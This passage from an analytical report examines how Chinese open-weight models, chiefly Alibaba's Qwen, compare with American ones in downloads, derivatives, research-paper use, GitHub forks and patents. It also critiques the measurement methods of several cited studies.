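Counting users instead of requests also changes the order of the Chinese companies. Qwen has several times as many downloads as DeepSeek in Lambert and Brand's totals, but DeepSeek has 9.6% and Qwen 4.6% in Longpre and colleagues' ranking. Praas and colleagues point out that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 do much better when each user counts once. Many people downloaded R1 out of curiosity, while small Qwen models suit automatic tests and software that downloads a fresh copy whenever it starts. Many Qwen users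 also get their copy from a group like LM Studio, and those downloads are counted under that group's name in the ranking.

### Tiny models and automatic downloads

Very small models make up most of any simple count of downloads. Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* analyses activity on the site from January to August 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with fewer than 1 billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads to date, and models with more than 100 billion accounted for 1%. Just 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads. An analysis of the 50 most downloaded accounts, posted on Hugging Face, found that 40% of their downloads were of models with fewer than 100 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of a typical small chatbot.

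The AI Wire reports that one embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is more than Lambert and Brand count for all Chinese language models in over two years. None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026. Thirteen are dated 2022 but may be older, because Hugging Face did not record creation dates before then. A comparison of countries based on every download would mainly compare the makers of old search and classification models, many of them American. Longpre and colleagues avoid this with their age limit, and Lambert and Brand do so by tracking only language models.

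Small models run on cheap machines and have many real users. Developers also release far more small models than large ones, which alone would raise small models' share of downloads. Hugging Face tried to allow for the difference in numbers by comparing typical models from the top ten in each size class. Those with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those above 100 billion.

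Automatic downloads still probably exaggerate the Chinese lead in raw counts, because Qwen includes so many small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, compared with 32.8 million for OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Lambert and Brand. By late May, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, had 207 million downloads. All of DeepSeek's models together had 128 million in January. Separate people probably don't account for most of that 207 million, though nobody outside Hugging Face can check. Small American models benefit in the same way. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B had 52 million downloads, and Google's gemma-3-1b-it had 36.5 million.

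Coding agents, which use a language model to carry out software tasks on their own, now add to the automatic traffic. The AI Wire reported that Anthropic's Claude Code made up 67.8% of agent traffic on Hugging Face in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. If agents account for a growing share of downloads, a change in one company's software could move a model up or down the rankings without anyone having chosen that model.

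### Use that never reaches the counter

Downloads understate the use of large models, by contrast, because a single download can supply a whole bank or cloud platform. Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Zhipu publish almost no models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, so downloads probably understate their reach the most. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash accounted for more than a quarter of open-model tokens on OpenRouter within about a month of its release, but Lambert and Brand found no corresponding rise in downloads.

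China is the largest gap in these counts. Since 2023, most of mainland China has been unable to reach Hugging Face without a workaround such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. Many developers there use ModelScope, which none of the three counts covers, or mirror sites, which may download a file from Hugging Face once and then serve it to thousands of people. Chinese developers presumably use Chinese models more than foreign developers do, so the counts probably understate worldwide use of Chinese models.

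Hugging Face's download totals leave out much of the home audience for Chinese models, which partly helps in measuring how far those models have spread abroad. The totals for American models include most of their home audience, because American developers can use the site freely. A Chinese lead on Hugging Face is therefore more surprising than the same lead would be on a site open to everyone. The totals still include some demand from China, since a developer in Shanghai can reach the site through a VPN or a server in Singapore.

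### Comparing models of the same size

Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to compare models without letting the small ones win automatically. They sort models into seven size classes and compare each model with others in its class at the same age. For a model m in size class b, t days after its release:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the model's total downloads since its release. C₁₀ is the total that the tenth-ranked model in its class had at the same age. A score of 1 means the two totals are equal. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-ranked model rather than the class average because one very popular model can raise the average about tenfold.

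Two releases with almost the same number of downloads can score very differently. Qwen3.5-4B is a small Alibaba model from February 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is much larger and is one of several American alternatives to the Chinese models.

| Days after release | Qwen3.5-4B downloads | RAM | gpt-oss-120b downloads | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 166,000 | 6.97 | 429,000 | 19.19 |
| 14 | 751,000 | 8.93 | 788,000 | 10.18 |
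| 30 | 2.4 million | 4.80 | 2.7 million | 13.09 |
| 60 | 6.3 million | 4.09 | 6.5 million | 13.68 |
| 90 | – | – | 10.3 million | 21.68 |
| 180 | – | – | 21.5 million | 20.31 |

After 60 days, the tenth most downloaded model with 1 to 5 billion parameters had about 1.5 million downloads. Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million, a little over 4 times as many, so its score was a little over 4. The tenth most downloaded model with 100 to 250 billion parameters had only about 475,000, which gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a score of nearly 14. The OpenAI model did much better for its size, although its raw total was only 3% higher than Qwen's.

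The rise in gpt-oss-120b's score from 13.68 to 21.68 over the next month is not evidence that it was pulling further ahead of its rivals. Dividing its downloads by its score gives a tenth-place figure of 475,000 on both dates, so the score rose because gpt-oss-120b kept collecting downloads while the comparison figure stayed the same. Only models old enough to have reached a given age count toward tenth place at that age, so the figure can fall as newer models drop out. When that happens, Lambert and Brand carry the earlier, higher value forward.

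The size classes can mislead as well. Lambert and Brand sort models by total parameters, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion, so it is much cheaper to run than an older model in the same class that uses all its parameters. This lower cost may explain part of its success against its class.

Early scores do not always predict later adoption. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a RAM score of 0.59, and Lambert and Brand list it among the underperformers. By their snapshot of 23 May 2026, less than 180 days after its release, it had 16 million downloads, the fourth highest total among models above 250 billion parameters. Either users took it up late or automatic systems began fetching it. RAM cannot distinguish between the two because it uses raw downloads.

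Lambert and Brand take the high scores of gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super as a sign that American models remain relatively popular. Both had excellent launches, but so did some large Chinese models. Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 7.43 after 90 days, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 9.55. The scores show that an American company can still win a large audience with a single good release. They don't measure which country leads overall, because RAM removes the advantage Alibaba gets from publishing models in so many sizes.

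### Where the downloaders are

All three national comparisons sort downloads by the model's country of origin, so a Qwen download in Texas counts for China. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Lambert and Brand report where the downloaders were, so their figures cannot show how many Americans use Chinese models.

The most direct evidence of where models are used is Hugging Face's finding that a model's use is typically heaviest in its home region. The March 2026 report suggested that developers choose models that handle their own language well and meet similar technical needs. The finding comes from a passage about countries that are paying for their own models, such as South Korea, and the passage does not explain how Hugging Face located users. The finding also doesn't show how popular Chinese models are in the United States, since they could be most popular in China and still be the first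 choice of many American developers.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the block on the mainland. If few people in China can reach the site, its logs should contain relatively few Chinese downloads of Chinese models. The "region" may include Hong Kong and Singapore, many mainland users may get around the block, or the pattern may hold mainly in other countries. Even a complete log of IP addresses would be only a rough guide to where users are, because a German company renting a server in Virginia would be counted as American, and a student in Shanghai using a VPN server in Japan would be counted as Japanese.

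In its January 2026 post, Hugging Face also said that users in Southeast Asia and Africa had heavily adopted DeepSeek because of its low cost, open weights and support for many languages, but it gave no numbers for either region.

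## The descendants of Qwen: who builds on Alibaba's models and what Alibaba gets back

Derivatives are better evidence than downloads of whose weights people build on, because fine-tuning a model and publishing the result takes work, while someone may download a model and never use it. By early 2026, about seven in ten new derivatives of the main language models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, and nearly all of those were based on Alibaba's Qwen.

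### How researchers count derivatives

Longpre and colleagues had annotators check by hand whether models in their study were derivatives. The annotators looked for the parent model's name in each model's description, repository and any accompanying paper.

Nobody can do this for millions of repositories, so large counts rely on the optional base_model field. Specialists in tracing model ancestry depend on it too. For example, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the parent models declared there as the most reliable ground truth for testing its method.

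Lambert and Brand count an upload only if it has more than five downloads and its declared parent is one of the language models they track. They leave out copies for home computers, in formats such as GGUF and MLX. Those copies show that people want to run a model, but not that anyone has developed it further.

The download minimum removes uploads that nobody uses, but determined spammers can get past it. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to such spam. They report shares of each month's new derivatives, so one spammer can change the result a lot. Suppose developers upload 1,000 genuine derivatives in a month and 200 are based on Qwen, a 20% share. If one account adds 500 near-identical Qwen models and a script downloads each six times, Qwen's share rises to 700 out of 1,500, or 47%.

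The spike also makes it harder to tell when Qwen took the lead. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the main base model "as early as June 2024", the month they consider distorted. They also write that Llama's lead in derivatives was largest in the second half of that year. The release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 is a safer starting point for Qwen's rise.

Missing tags lower the total for every family. They distort the shares only if users of one family name the parent model more reliably than users of another, a difference Lambert and Brand do not estimate.

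### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

In November 2023, Chinese models accounted for 10% of new derivatives. Most developers were building on Mistral, whose share reached 57% in December, or on Llama, which had 25% in November. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and Llama's share peaked at 44% in August. Qwen's share was 1% at the start of 2024. It held at least 40% from May 2025 and reached 69% in February 2026, when Llama had 11%. Chinese models together had 70% that month, and European models 4%.

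The other Chinese makers therefore contributed only about one percentage point combined, and Alibaba was responsible for almost all of the reversal in derivatives. Many people use the large models from DeepSeek and Moonshot through hosting services, but few can afford to fine-tune a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

February 2026 was probably an unusually good month for Qwen, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand warn that the release may exaggerate Qwen's lead in February downloads, and the same caution seems to apply to derivatives. Llama's falling share doesn't necessarily mean that developers made fewer Llama derivatives, since the total number of derivatives may have grown.

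### Why the totals range from 113,000 to 300,000

Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. By August it counted 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to its summer report, as quoted by the technology analysis firm Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times Llama's total, which would therefore be about 32,000. Google's models had 82,506, though that count probably includes descendants of older models such as BERT, which Lambert and Brand don't track.

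Unlike Lambert and Brand's shares, these totals appear to include repackaged copies. The AI Wire reports that the summer analysis found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, which would be about 19% of the 151,448.

Hugging Face's March figure rises above 200,000 when it includes every model tagged with Qwen. In its post, Hugging Face does not explain what the extra models are. A tag can refer to a model's architecture as well as its parent, so the larger figure probably adds models whose makers left the base_model field empty. It may also add a few that only use Qwen's architecture.

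Alibaba's own totals are higher. China Daily (2026) reported that the Qwen team counted over 180,000 derivatives in January. In August the company put the number above 300,000, from more than 460 original models, in a statement quoted in Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article reposted by the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, gives both this figure and the 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone". Alibaba presumably includes ModelScope and other platforms, so it could count a model twice if it was uploaded to two sites.

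Alibaba may also be counting more than Qwen. In a slide presentation, Alibaba Cloud reported over 200,000 derivatives of "Tongyi" models, and its Tongyi Lab makes the Wan image and video generators as well as Qwen. Hugging Face's narrower count is best for comparing Qwen with Llama, because the site presumably applies the same rule to both.

### Why developers chose Qwen

Qwen comes in many sizes. The Qwen3 series alone has 66 models, so a developer can test an idea cheaply on one with 600 million parameters and then repeat it on a larger one. Qwen has 44% of tracked downloads among models below 10 billion parameters, which are the cheapest to fine-tune. DeepSeek leads only among models above 250 billion parameters.

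Alibaba also releases new versions often. Hugging Face cites research showing that users engage with an open model for about six weeks on average, so a maker that pauses for a year loses developers to newer models. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two large versions, neither of which suited a hobbyist with one graphics card.

Many Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company sell a derivative, keep its changes private and, unlike Llama's licence, give the derivative any name. Permissive terms are common among Chinese makers. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters in Hugging Face's summer report, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used the similarly permissive MIT licence, according to the article reposted by CCPIT.

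None of these advantages would have been enough alone. Mistral released its early models under Apache 2.0, and both Mistral and Google kept publishing new models, but neither kept pace with Qwen in adoption. Qwen probably pulled ahead because its models performed better. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who can download any model for free tend to choose the best one.

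Once Qwen was common, its popularity became another reason to choose it. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that Qwen replaced Llama in 2025 as the default choice for many tasks. Developers who remove models' safeguards also appear to choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026).

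Developers' default choice of model can change quickly, however. Analysts at theCUBE Research warn Meta that an installed base "is not permanent". The warning also applies to Alibaba, because a developer who fine-tuned Qwen last year can use the same training data to fine-tune another company's model this year.

### Who makes the derivatives

Lambert and Brand sort both derivatives and downloads by the country of the original model's maker, so their 70% figure does not measure how many of the derivatives' developers are Chinese.

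Volunteers and small groups do much of the repackaging. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, after Qwen and Google. Many of Unsloth's files are Qwen models. If a developer names one of these copies as the parent, a count of direct derivatives can miss the connection to Alibaba.

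Some of Alibaba's Chinese competitors also build on Qwen. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write descriptions of videos and published it as Tarsier2-Recap-7b. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by training the Qwen model on R1's outputs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory adapted a small Qwen model to control robots.

Qwen's users abroad include public bodies, such as Singapore's national AI programme, and American companies. The AI Wire reports that most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models. AMD and Nvidia published more new open models than anyone else that year, and they use these models to demonstrate their chips. Some of the large American releases may therefore be Chinese models converted for American hardware, with little or no new training.

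### What Alibaba gets back

Apache 2.0 doesn't oblige anyone to pay Alibaba or share improvements with it, so any return must be indirect. The most valuable return would be cloud customers. A company might build a product on a free Qwen model, outgrow its own machines, and then rent computing power from Alibaba Cloud, which already offers the whole Qwen family. Rai reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa, among other markets. In China, Alibaba also runs ModelScope, which grew from 1 million users in April 2023 to 16 million in June 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). ModelScope brings developers to a site Alibaba controls, whereas on Hugging Face Alibaba sees little more than download totals.

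Alibaba Cloud advertises the models derived from Qwen alongside its own growth, which was 34% in the September quarter of 2025. A year later, quarterly revenue from AI-related products had more than doubled to 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion), according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). These figures don't show that the derivatives brought in customers, because demand for AI computing was rising anyway and the revenue includes sales of closed models.

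In the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, a person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained that the Qwen team had concentrated too much on benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Senior managers had been pressing Lin Junyang, who led the team, about the cost of training open models, especially after rivals' new models beat Qwen at coding. The source may have been taking sides in an internal dispute, but Alibaba's releases in 2026 also suggest that it was unsure of the benefit of open models.

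Alibaba released two smaller Qwen3.6 models but withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It also began charging for its coding tool. In August it changed course and released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). At the same time, it sold access to the model abroad at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

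That same month, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from the next open-weight version. In November, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max with closed weights. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, although Qwen3.7-Max was also closed.

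Alibaba plausibly has a commercial reason to treat large and small models differently. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes up 4.8 terabytes, so very few developers can fine-tune it, but rival cloud companies can run it and sell access for less than Alibaba does. Most derivatives are built on small models, which probably take few sales from Alibaba.

Alibaba also gets free engineering. Outsiders made over 28,000 of the GGUF conversions, which let people run Qwen on ordinary computers. Users can report faults they find, and Alibaba can study any published derivative. People who write fine-tuning tools have good reason to support the most common base model first. This must save Alibaba some work, but there is no good estimate of how much.

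Fame can help a laboratory recruit, though it probably matters more to a start-up than to Alibaba, which is already well known. Qwen's fame did not prevent turnover among the team's leaders in 2026. Alibaba can also cite Qwen's popularity to investors. In a statement on its results, it called Qwen the world's most widely used open-source model family and described it as central to its AI business.

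### The "Two Loops" argument

China could gain from open models even if Alibaba never recovered their cost. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this. Luong is a staff analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Commission published the paper in March 2026 but does not necessarily endorse it.

In the first loop, through software, a Chinese laboratory releases a model, and other Chinese laboratories improve or adapt it without paying for the original training. The better models attract more users, who make further improvements. New companies can also become known this way. Luong cites MiniMax, whose share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

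The second loop involves companies that use AI in factories, warehouses and robots. Free models make AI cheaper for these companies to use, and their operations produce data that isn't available on the internet. Developers use the data to train better models, which the companies then use for more demanding work. Small models connect the two loops, because a factory can fine-tune one without advanced chips to spot defects on its production line. Luong concludes that American export controls, which target the chips used to train the largest models, do little to slow the second loop.

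The evidence of reuse in the first loop is reasonably good. ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory saved the cost of training a base model. But Luong overstates the ByteDance case by calling its video model the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025. A note to the ranking gives a threshold of 3 billion parameters, and most of the site's downloads are of smaller models. Luong also relies on the total of over 100,000 Qwen derivatives, which includes quantised copies and work by people outside China, so it is evidence of Qwen's popularity but not of a benefit to Chinese industry in particular.

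A loop also requires Alibaba to get something back from those who build on its models. ByteDance published its model, so Alibaba's engineers could learn from it, but Luong does not show that they did. DeepSeek's use of Qwen isn't conclusive evidence of a loop either, because DeepSeek made similar models from Llama and would have had a base model without Alibaba.

The evidence for the second loop is much weaker. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where cameras and AI improved quality inspection, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The paper doesn't name the model, so the factory may not have used an open one. It also doesn't show that any data reached a model developer. A factory that runs Qwen on its own machines can keep its data to itself. A closed model on Alibaba's cloud might return more data to Alibaba, if the contract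 allowed it.

Luong acknowledges several of the obstacles. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Chinese models had also not clearly gained ground in consumer applications. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. Web traffic is weak evidence about factories, however, so these figures don't test the second loop.

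The opposite view is that open weights are simply a gift to whoever uses them. For most fine-tuners, the gift is worth the difference between Qwen and the next-best free model, because without Qwen they would have used Llama, Gemma or Mistral. Few would have paid to train an equivalent model themselves. If Alibaba trained its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 36 trillion tokens that Luong lists for the much larger Qwen3-Max, the training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Renting the chips for that would cost around $6 million at the rates assumed earlier for Llama.

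A manufacturer in Germany or Ohio can use Alibaba's open models on the same terms as one in Guangdong. If Chinese industry gains more from them, it is because China has more factories and subsidises their use of AI. Those advantages would also help it use a closed Chinese model or an open American one. Openness still matters to small Chinese firms, which can adapt a model without paying for access.

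Qwen gives Chinese firms a more secure supply of models. In 2023 many of them depended on Llama, and Meta or the US government could have stopped further releases. They now depend largely on Alibaba, which kept its best model closed in November 2026 but had released a capable 27-billion-parameter model in August. A factory that needs a small model to inspect parts would find the August release more useful.

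## Research papers, code copies and patents: which country's scientists and firms use whose models

Research papers are the best public evidence of whether scientists outside China use Chinese models, because they usually name the model and they list the authors' institutions. Counts of downloads and derivatives leave out institutions and can reflect little of a model's use. A sociologist who runs Qwen on a university server to sort interview transcripts, for example, uploads no derivative and may add only one download to Alibaba's count. Researchers have also tried to trace use through copies of code and through patents, but both are harder to interpret.

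### Which models scientists choose

Dunivin searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors used a language model in their research. About 40% used a single model family, such as GPT or Qwen, and the rest used several. Dunivin treats the single-family papers as better evidence of preference, because researchers who compare models tend to include every well-known one.

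In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of the 16,125 papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Chinese families made up about 60% of those open-weight choices. Qwen was used in 22.0% of the 16,125 papers, which is half of the open-weight choices, and DeepSeek in 3.0%. Among the American open-weight families, Llama fell to 8.6% from 12.0% the year before, while Google's Gemma had 1.9% and OpenAI's gpt-oss 0.7%. GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%.

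Qwen was even more common in the 29,000 papers that used several model families, appearing in 62.1% of them, almost as often as GPT (64.6%). Llama's share fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%. Scientists publish some months after they run their experiments, so these figures lag behind actual use. Dunivin expects gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025, and the newer Kimi models to become more common in later papers.

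### What a Chinese affiliation changes

To see who was choosing Qwen, Dunivin checked the first and last authors listed on 48,129 single-family papers. In 28.9% of the papers, at least one of the two worked at an institution in China. In another 11.5%, neither did, but software classified one of the two names as Chinese. Dunivin treats the names only as a rough sign of a possible connection, because a name doesn't establish nationality or residence. The remaining 59.6% had no visible link to China.

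After adjustment for publication date and research field, papers from Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, compared with papers with no link to China. The odds are the probability that a paper uses such a model divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a paper with no link to China has a 25% chance of using one, its odds are 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Multiplying by 2.23 gives odds of 0.74, or a probability of about 43%, so in this example a paper from a Chinese institution is about 1.7 times as likely to use an open-weight model, not 2.23 times. Without the adjustment for field, the odds ratio was 2.87, because Chinese researchers publish more in fields where open models are common. For papers by Chinese-named authors at institutions elsewhere, the ratio was only 1.23.

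A second calculation estimated the probability that a paper using only one model family used Chinese open-weight models rather than any others, assuming the same mix of fields in every group.

| First or last author | Chinese open-weight, 2023 | Chinese open-weight, 2026 | Other open-weight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| Chinese name, outside China | 0.6% | 15.4% | About 18.5% |
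| No visible link | 0.3% | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Scientists at Chinese institutions were four times as likely as scientists without such ties to choose a Chinese open model, and slightly less likely to choose any other open model. If they cared mainly about openness, they would probably have used other open models such as Llama and Gemma more as well. Dunivin could not separate the effects of price, performance, language and access. Access probably matters a lot, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in mainland China.

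Hardly any unlinked scientists used a Chinese open model in 2023, but about one in eleven did by 2026. They still chose other open models twice as often as Chinese ones, so the reversal seen in downloads and derivatives had not occurred in this group. The group includes Americans, Europeans, Indians and others, and Dunivin gives no separate figure for the United States.

Among the papers whose authors Dunivin could place in a country, open-weight use rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and the first half of 2026, from 12.8% to 35.8% after rounding. Dunivin divided this growth among the three groups. If p is the proportion of a group's papers that use open-weight models and w is the group's share of all the papers, its contribution is:

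(average w × change in p) + (average p × change in w)

The first term measures the change in a group's habits, and the second measures the change in its share of the sample. The terms for Chinese institutions were +12.1 and −1.9 points, a net contribution of 10.2 points. That was 44% of the growth, although Chinese institutions wrote only about a quarter of the 2026 papers. Authors with no visible link to China contributed 9.2 points, or 40%, and Chinese-named authors elsewhere contributed 3.7 points.

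Missing affiliations weaken these figures. Dunivin found a country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, compared with 77.1% of single-family papers over the whole period. This is partly why open-weight use in 2026 is 35.8% in this sample but 44.0% among all single-family papers. Coverage also fell more steeply for authors with Chinese names, from 88.7% in 2025 to 62.8% in 2026, so late record-keeping may partly explain the apparent decline in Chinese institutions' share. The estimates for 2026 are probably too low for every group. The true gap between Chinese and other institutions could be wider or narrower, depending on who wrote the Qwen papers that Dunivin found no country for.

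### Why another study found the two countries alike

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*. They report that American and Chinese researchers adopt Chinese open models at "broadly comparable rates". They searched only the titles and abstracts of papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before formal publication, for the names of five open-weight families: Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. They assigned each paper to the country with the most authors.

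The sociologist's paper would not appear in such a search, because its abstract would report only what the interviewees said. The paper would name Qwen in its methods section, where Dunivin's full-text search would find it. Engineers in Seattle and Shanghai who compare Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are likely to name all three in the abstract, and engineers in both countries will pick much the same models because readers expect to see them. Jin and colleagues therefore measured mostly research about models, in which both countries behave alike. Their result is compatible with Dunivin's gap, which comes from papers that use one model as a tool.

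The two studies also compared different things. Jin and colleagues left out GPT, Claude and Gemini, so they could not have seen Chinese scientists choosing open models over closed ones. Their main chart shows each country's share of the mentions of each model family. To compare adoption rates, they would also have to divide each country's mentions by the number of papers it produces. Naming a model in an abstract doesn't prove that the researchers used it, and Dunivin checked use separately. Dunivin's evidence is therefore better for judging which model a scientist relies on. Jin and colleagues' evidence does support the narrower claim that American AI researchers routinely work with Chinese models.

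The same seems to hold inside companies. Jin and colleagues examined papers connected to 46 corporate groups, 35 American and 11 Chinese, each with at least five AI papers. Papers from both groups named American and Chinese models, with a slight preference for their own country's. However, a paper qualifies if an author's profile lists the company for that year, so a professor with a part-time post at an American company could bring in university work. Companies that publish this much are also unusual, and a researcher who compares Qwen with Llama in a paper may have no say in which model the employer sells. Disclosures by the few American companies that have acknowledged using a Chinese base model are better evidence about products.

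### Copies of code around four American policy events

Jin and colleagues make a causal claim in the title of their paper, based largely on data from GitHub, the American site where most open-source programmers store their code. A user who wants to work on someone else's project can "fork" it, which copies the code into their own account. Jin and colleagues counted forks of projects related to language models before and after four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip export controls of October 2022, their expansion in October 2023 and their revision in December 2024.

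Jin and colleagues used the week before each event as the baseline. Afterward, the average project gained 0.143 more forks (copies) a week from developers they associate with China, or about one for every 7 projects, and 0.012 more from those they associate with the United States, or about one for every 83. They conclude that Chinese developers, unsure of their future access to American chips and services, turned to models they could run themselves.

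GitHub's public records of forks do not include the user's country, so Jin and colleagues guessed it from the time of day. They assigned forks made in hours 0 to 17 to China, which gives it 18 of the 24 hours, and later forks to the United States. Their description of the method does not name the time zone. It is most likely Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which best covers the Chinese day and is used by GH Archive, the standard public record of GitHub activity.

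| City | Local hours counted as China | Local hours counted as the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 08:00–01:59 | 02:00–07:59 |
| Bangalore | 05:30–23:29 | 23:30–05:29 |
| Berlin | 01:00–18:59 | 19:00–00:59 |
| New York | 19:00–12:59 | 13:00–18:59 |
| San Francisco | 16:00–09:59 | 10:00–15:59 |

The "Chinese" series covers nearly all waking hours in China, but also the whole working day in India and Germany and the morning in New York. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reports in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* that the United States made about 22% of all recorded code changes on GitHub in 2025, followed by India and Germany. GitHub's *The State of the Octoverse* reports that activity peaks at about 11:00 and 15:00 local time. The rule would count a New York programmer's first peak as Chinese and the second as American.

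The Chinese window is three times as long as the American one, so an increase in forks spread evenly around the clock would add three forks to the Chinese series for every one it added to the American series. Jin and colleagues found a gap of about twelve to one. That is still about four to one per hour, so the length of the windows does not explain all of it. But the Chinese series would also include an increase in forks from Bangalore or Berlin. The data therefore show that forks rose more outside the American afternoon, without establishing that Chinese developers were responsible.

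Using another time zone would not fix the method. If the hours were in Beijing time, for example, the American series would cover evenings in China and early mornings in New York. Jin and colleagues also ran the comparison on a logarithmic scale. This reduces the influence of a few very popular projects but leaves every fork in the same time window.

The rise may have other causes. DeepSeek released V3 within four weeks of the December 2024 revision, and developers would have copied its code whatever the US government had done. A fork in the Chinese series also doesn't have to be of a Chinese project. A developer in Shanghai who forked Meta's Llama code would count toward the series, and would have copied code rather than weights. The same problem affects Jin and colleagues' finding that developers in both countries copied the projects for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, since they used the same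 hours to tell the countries apart.

*Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions* (2022) uses a better method, sorting programmers into 12 world regions by their email domains, names and the time-zone offset recorded with each code change. An offset can be ambiguous (nine hours ahead of UTC could mean Japan or eastern Russia), but it would at least distinguish programmers in Berlin from those in Beijing.

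As separate evidence for their argument, Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022, Chinese institutions published more papers, relative to American ones, on saving computing power, for example by compressing models or fine-tuning only a few of their weights. This is consistent with a response to scarce chips, but it does not show whose models the researchers were compressing.

### Almost no Chinese models in American patents

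Jin and colleagues also searched the full text of US patent applications and granted patents, and found frequent references to Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek. They suggest that companies experiment freely with Chinese models but become wary when lawyers, compliance officers and government customers get involved.

Publication delay is a simpler explanation, and Jin and colleagues describe no correction for it. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its first filing date. An application for something built on DeepSeek-R1, filed in the week of the model's release in January 2025, would have been published in late July 2026, after Jin and colleagues first posted their paper in June. Applications that followed the release of Qwen 2.5 would have started to appear in March 2026. Those that followed Llama 2 had been appearing since January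 2025, and those that followed ChatGPT since spring 2024.

The 18-month delay has exceptions. An applicant can file a short provisional version first and add detail up to a year later, and the office grants some patents sooner. Alibaba had released Qwen models before version 2.5, but few developers were building on them then. Still, most of the patents that Jin and colleagues could read came from a period when an American engineer had little reason to consider Qwen.

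Missing affiliations can't explain the gap in the patents, because the search for model names does not use the applicant's country. They do matter when comparing the patents with company papers, where a loose link to an employer may exaggerate how much American firms work with Chinese models. The papers also come from 46 research-minded groups, while anyone can apply for a US patent, including Chinese companies. Those companies have no obvious reason to hide their use of Qwen, so its near absence from the patents is some evidence against American caution being the main cause.

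Lawyers may still influence which models a patent names. An applicant must explain how to make and use the invention but can usually write "a large language model" without naming one. When a lawyer does add names, they often serve as examples, so a famous one such as ChatGPT works well even if the engineers used a different model. A cautious lawyer might also leave out a Chinese model that could worry a defence customer. Jin and colleagues offer no interviews or internal documents that would show how often lawyers make these choices.

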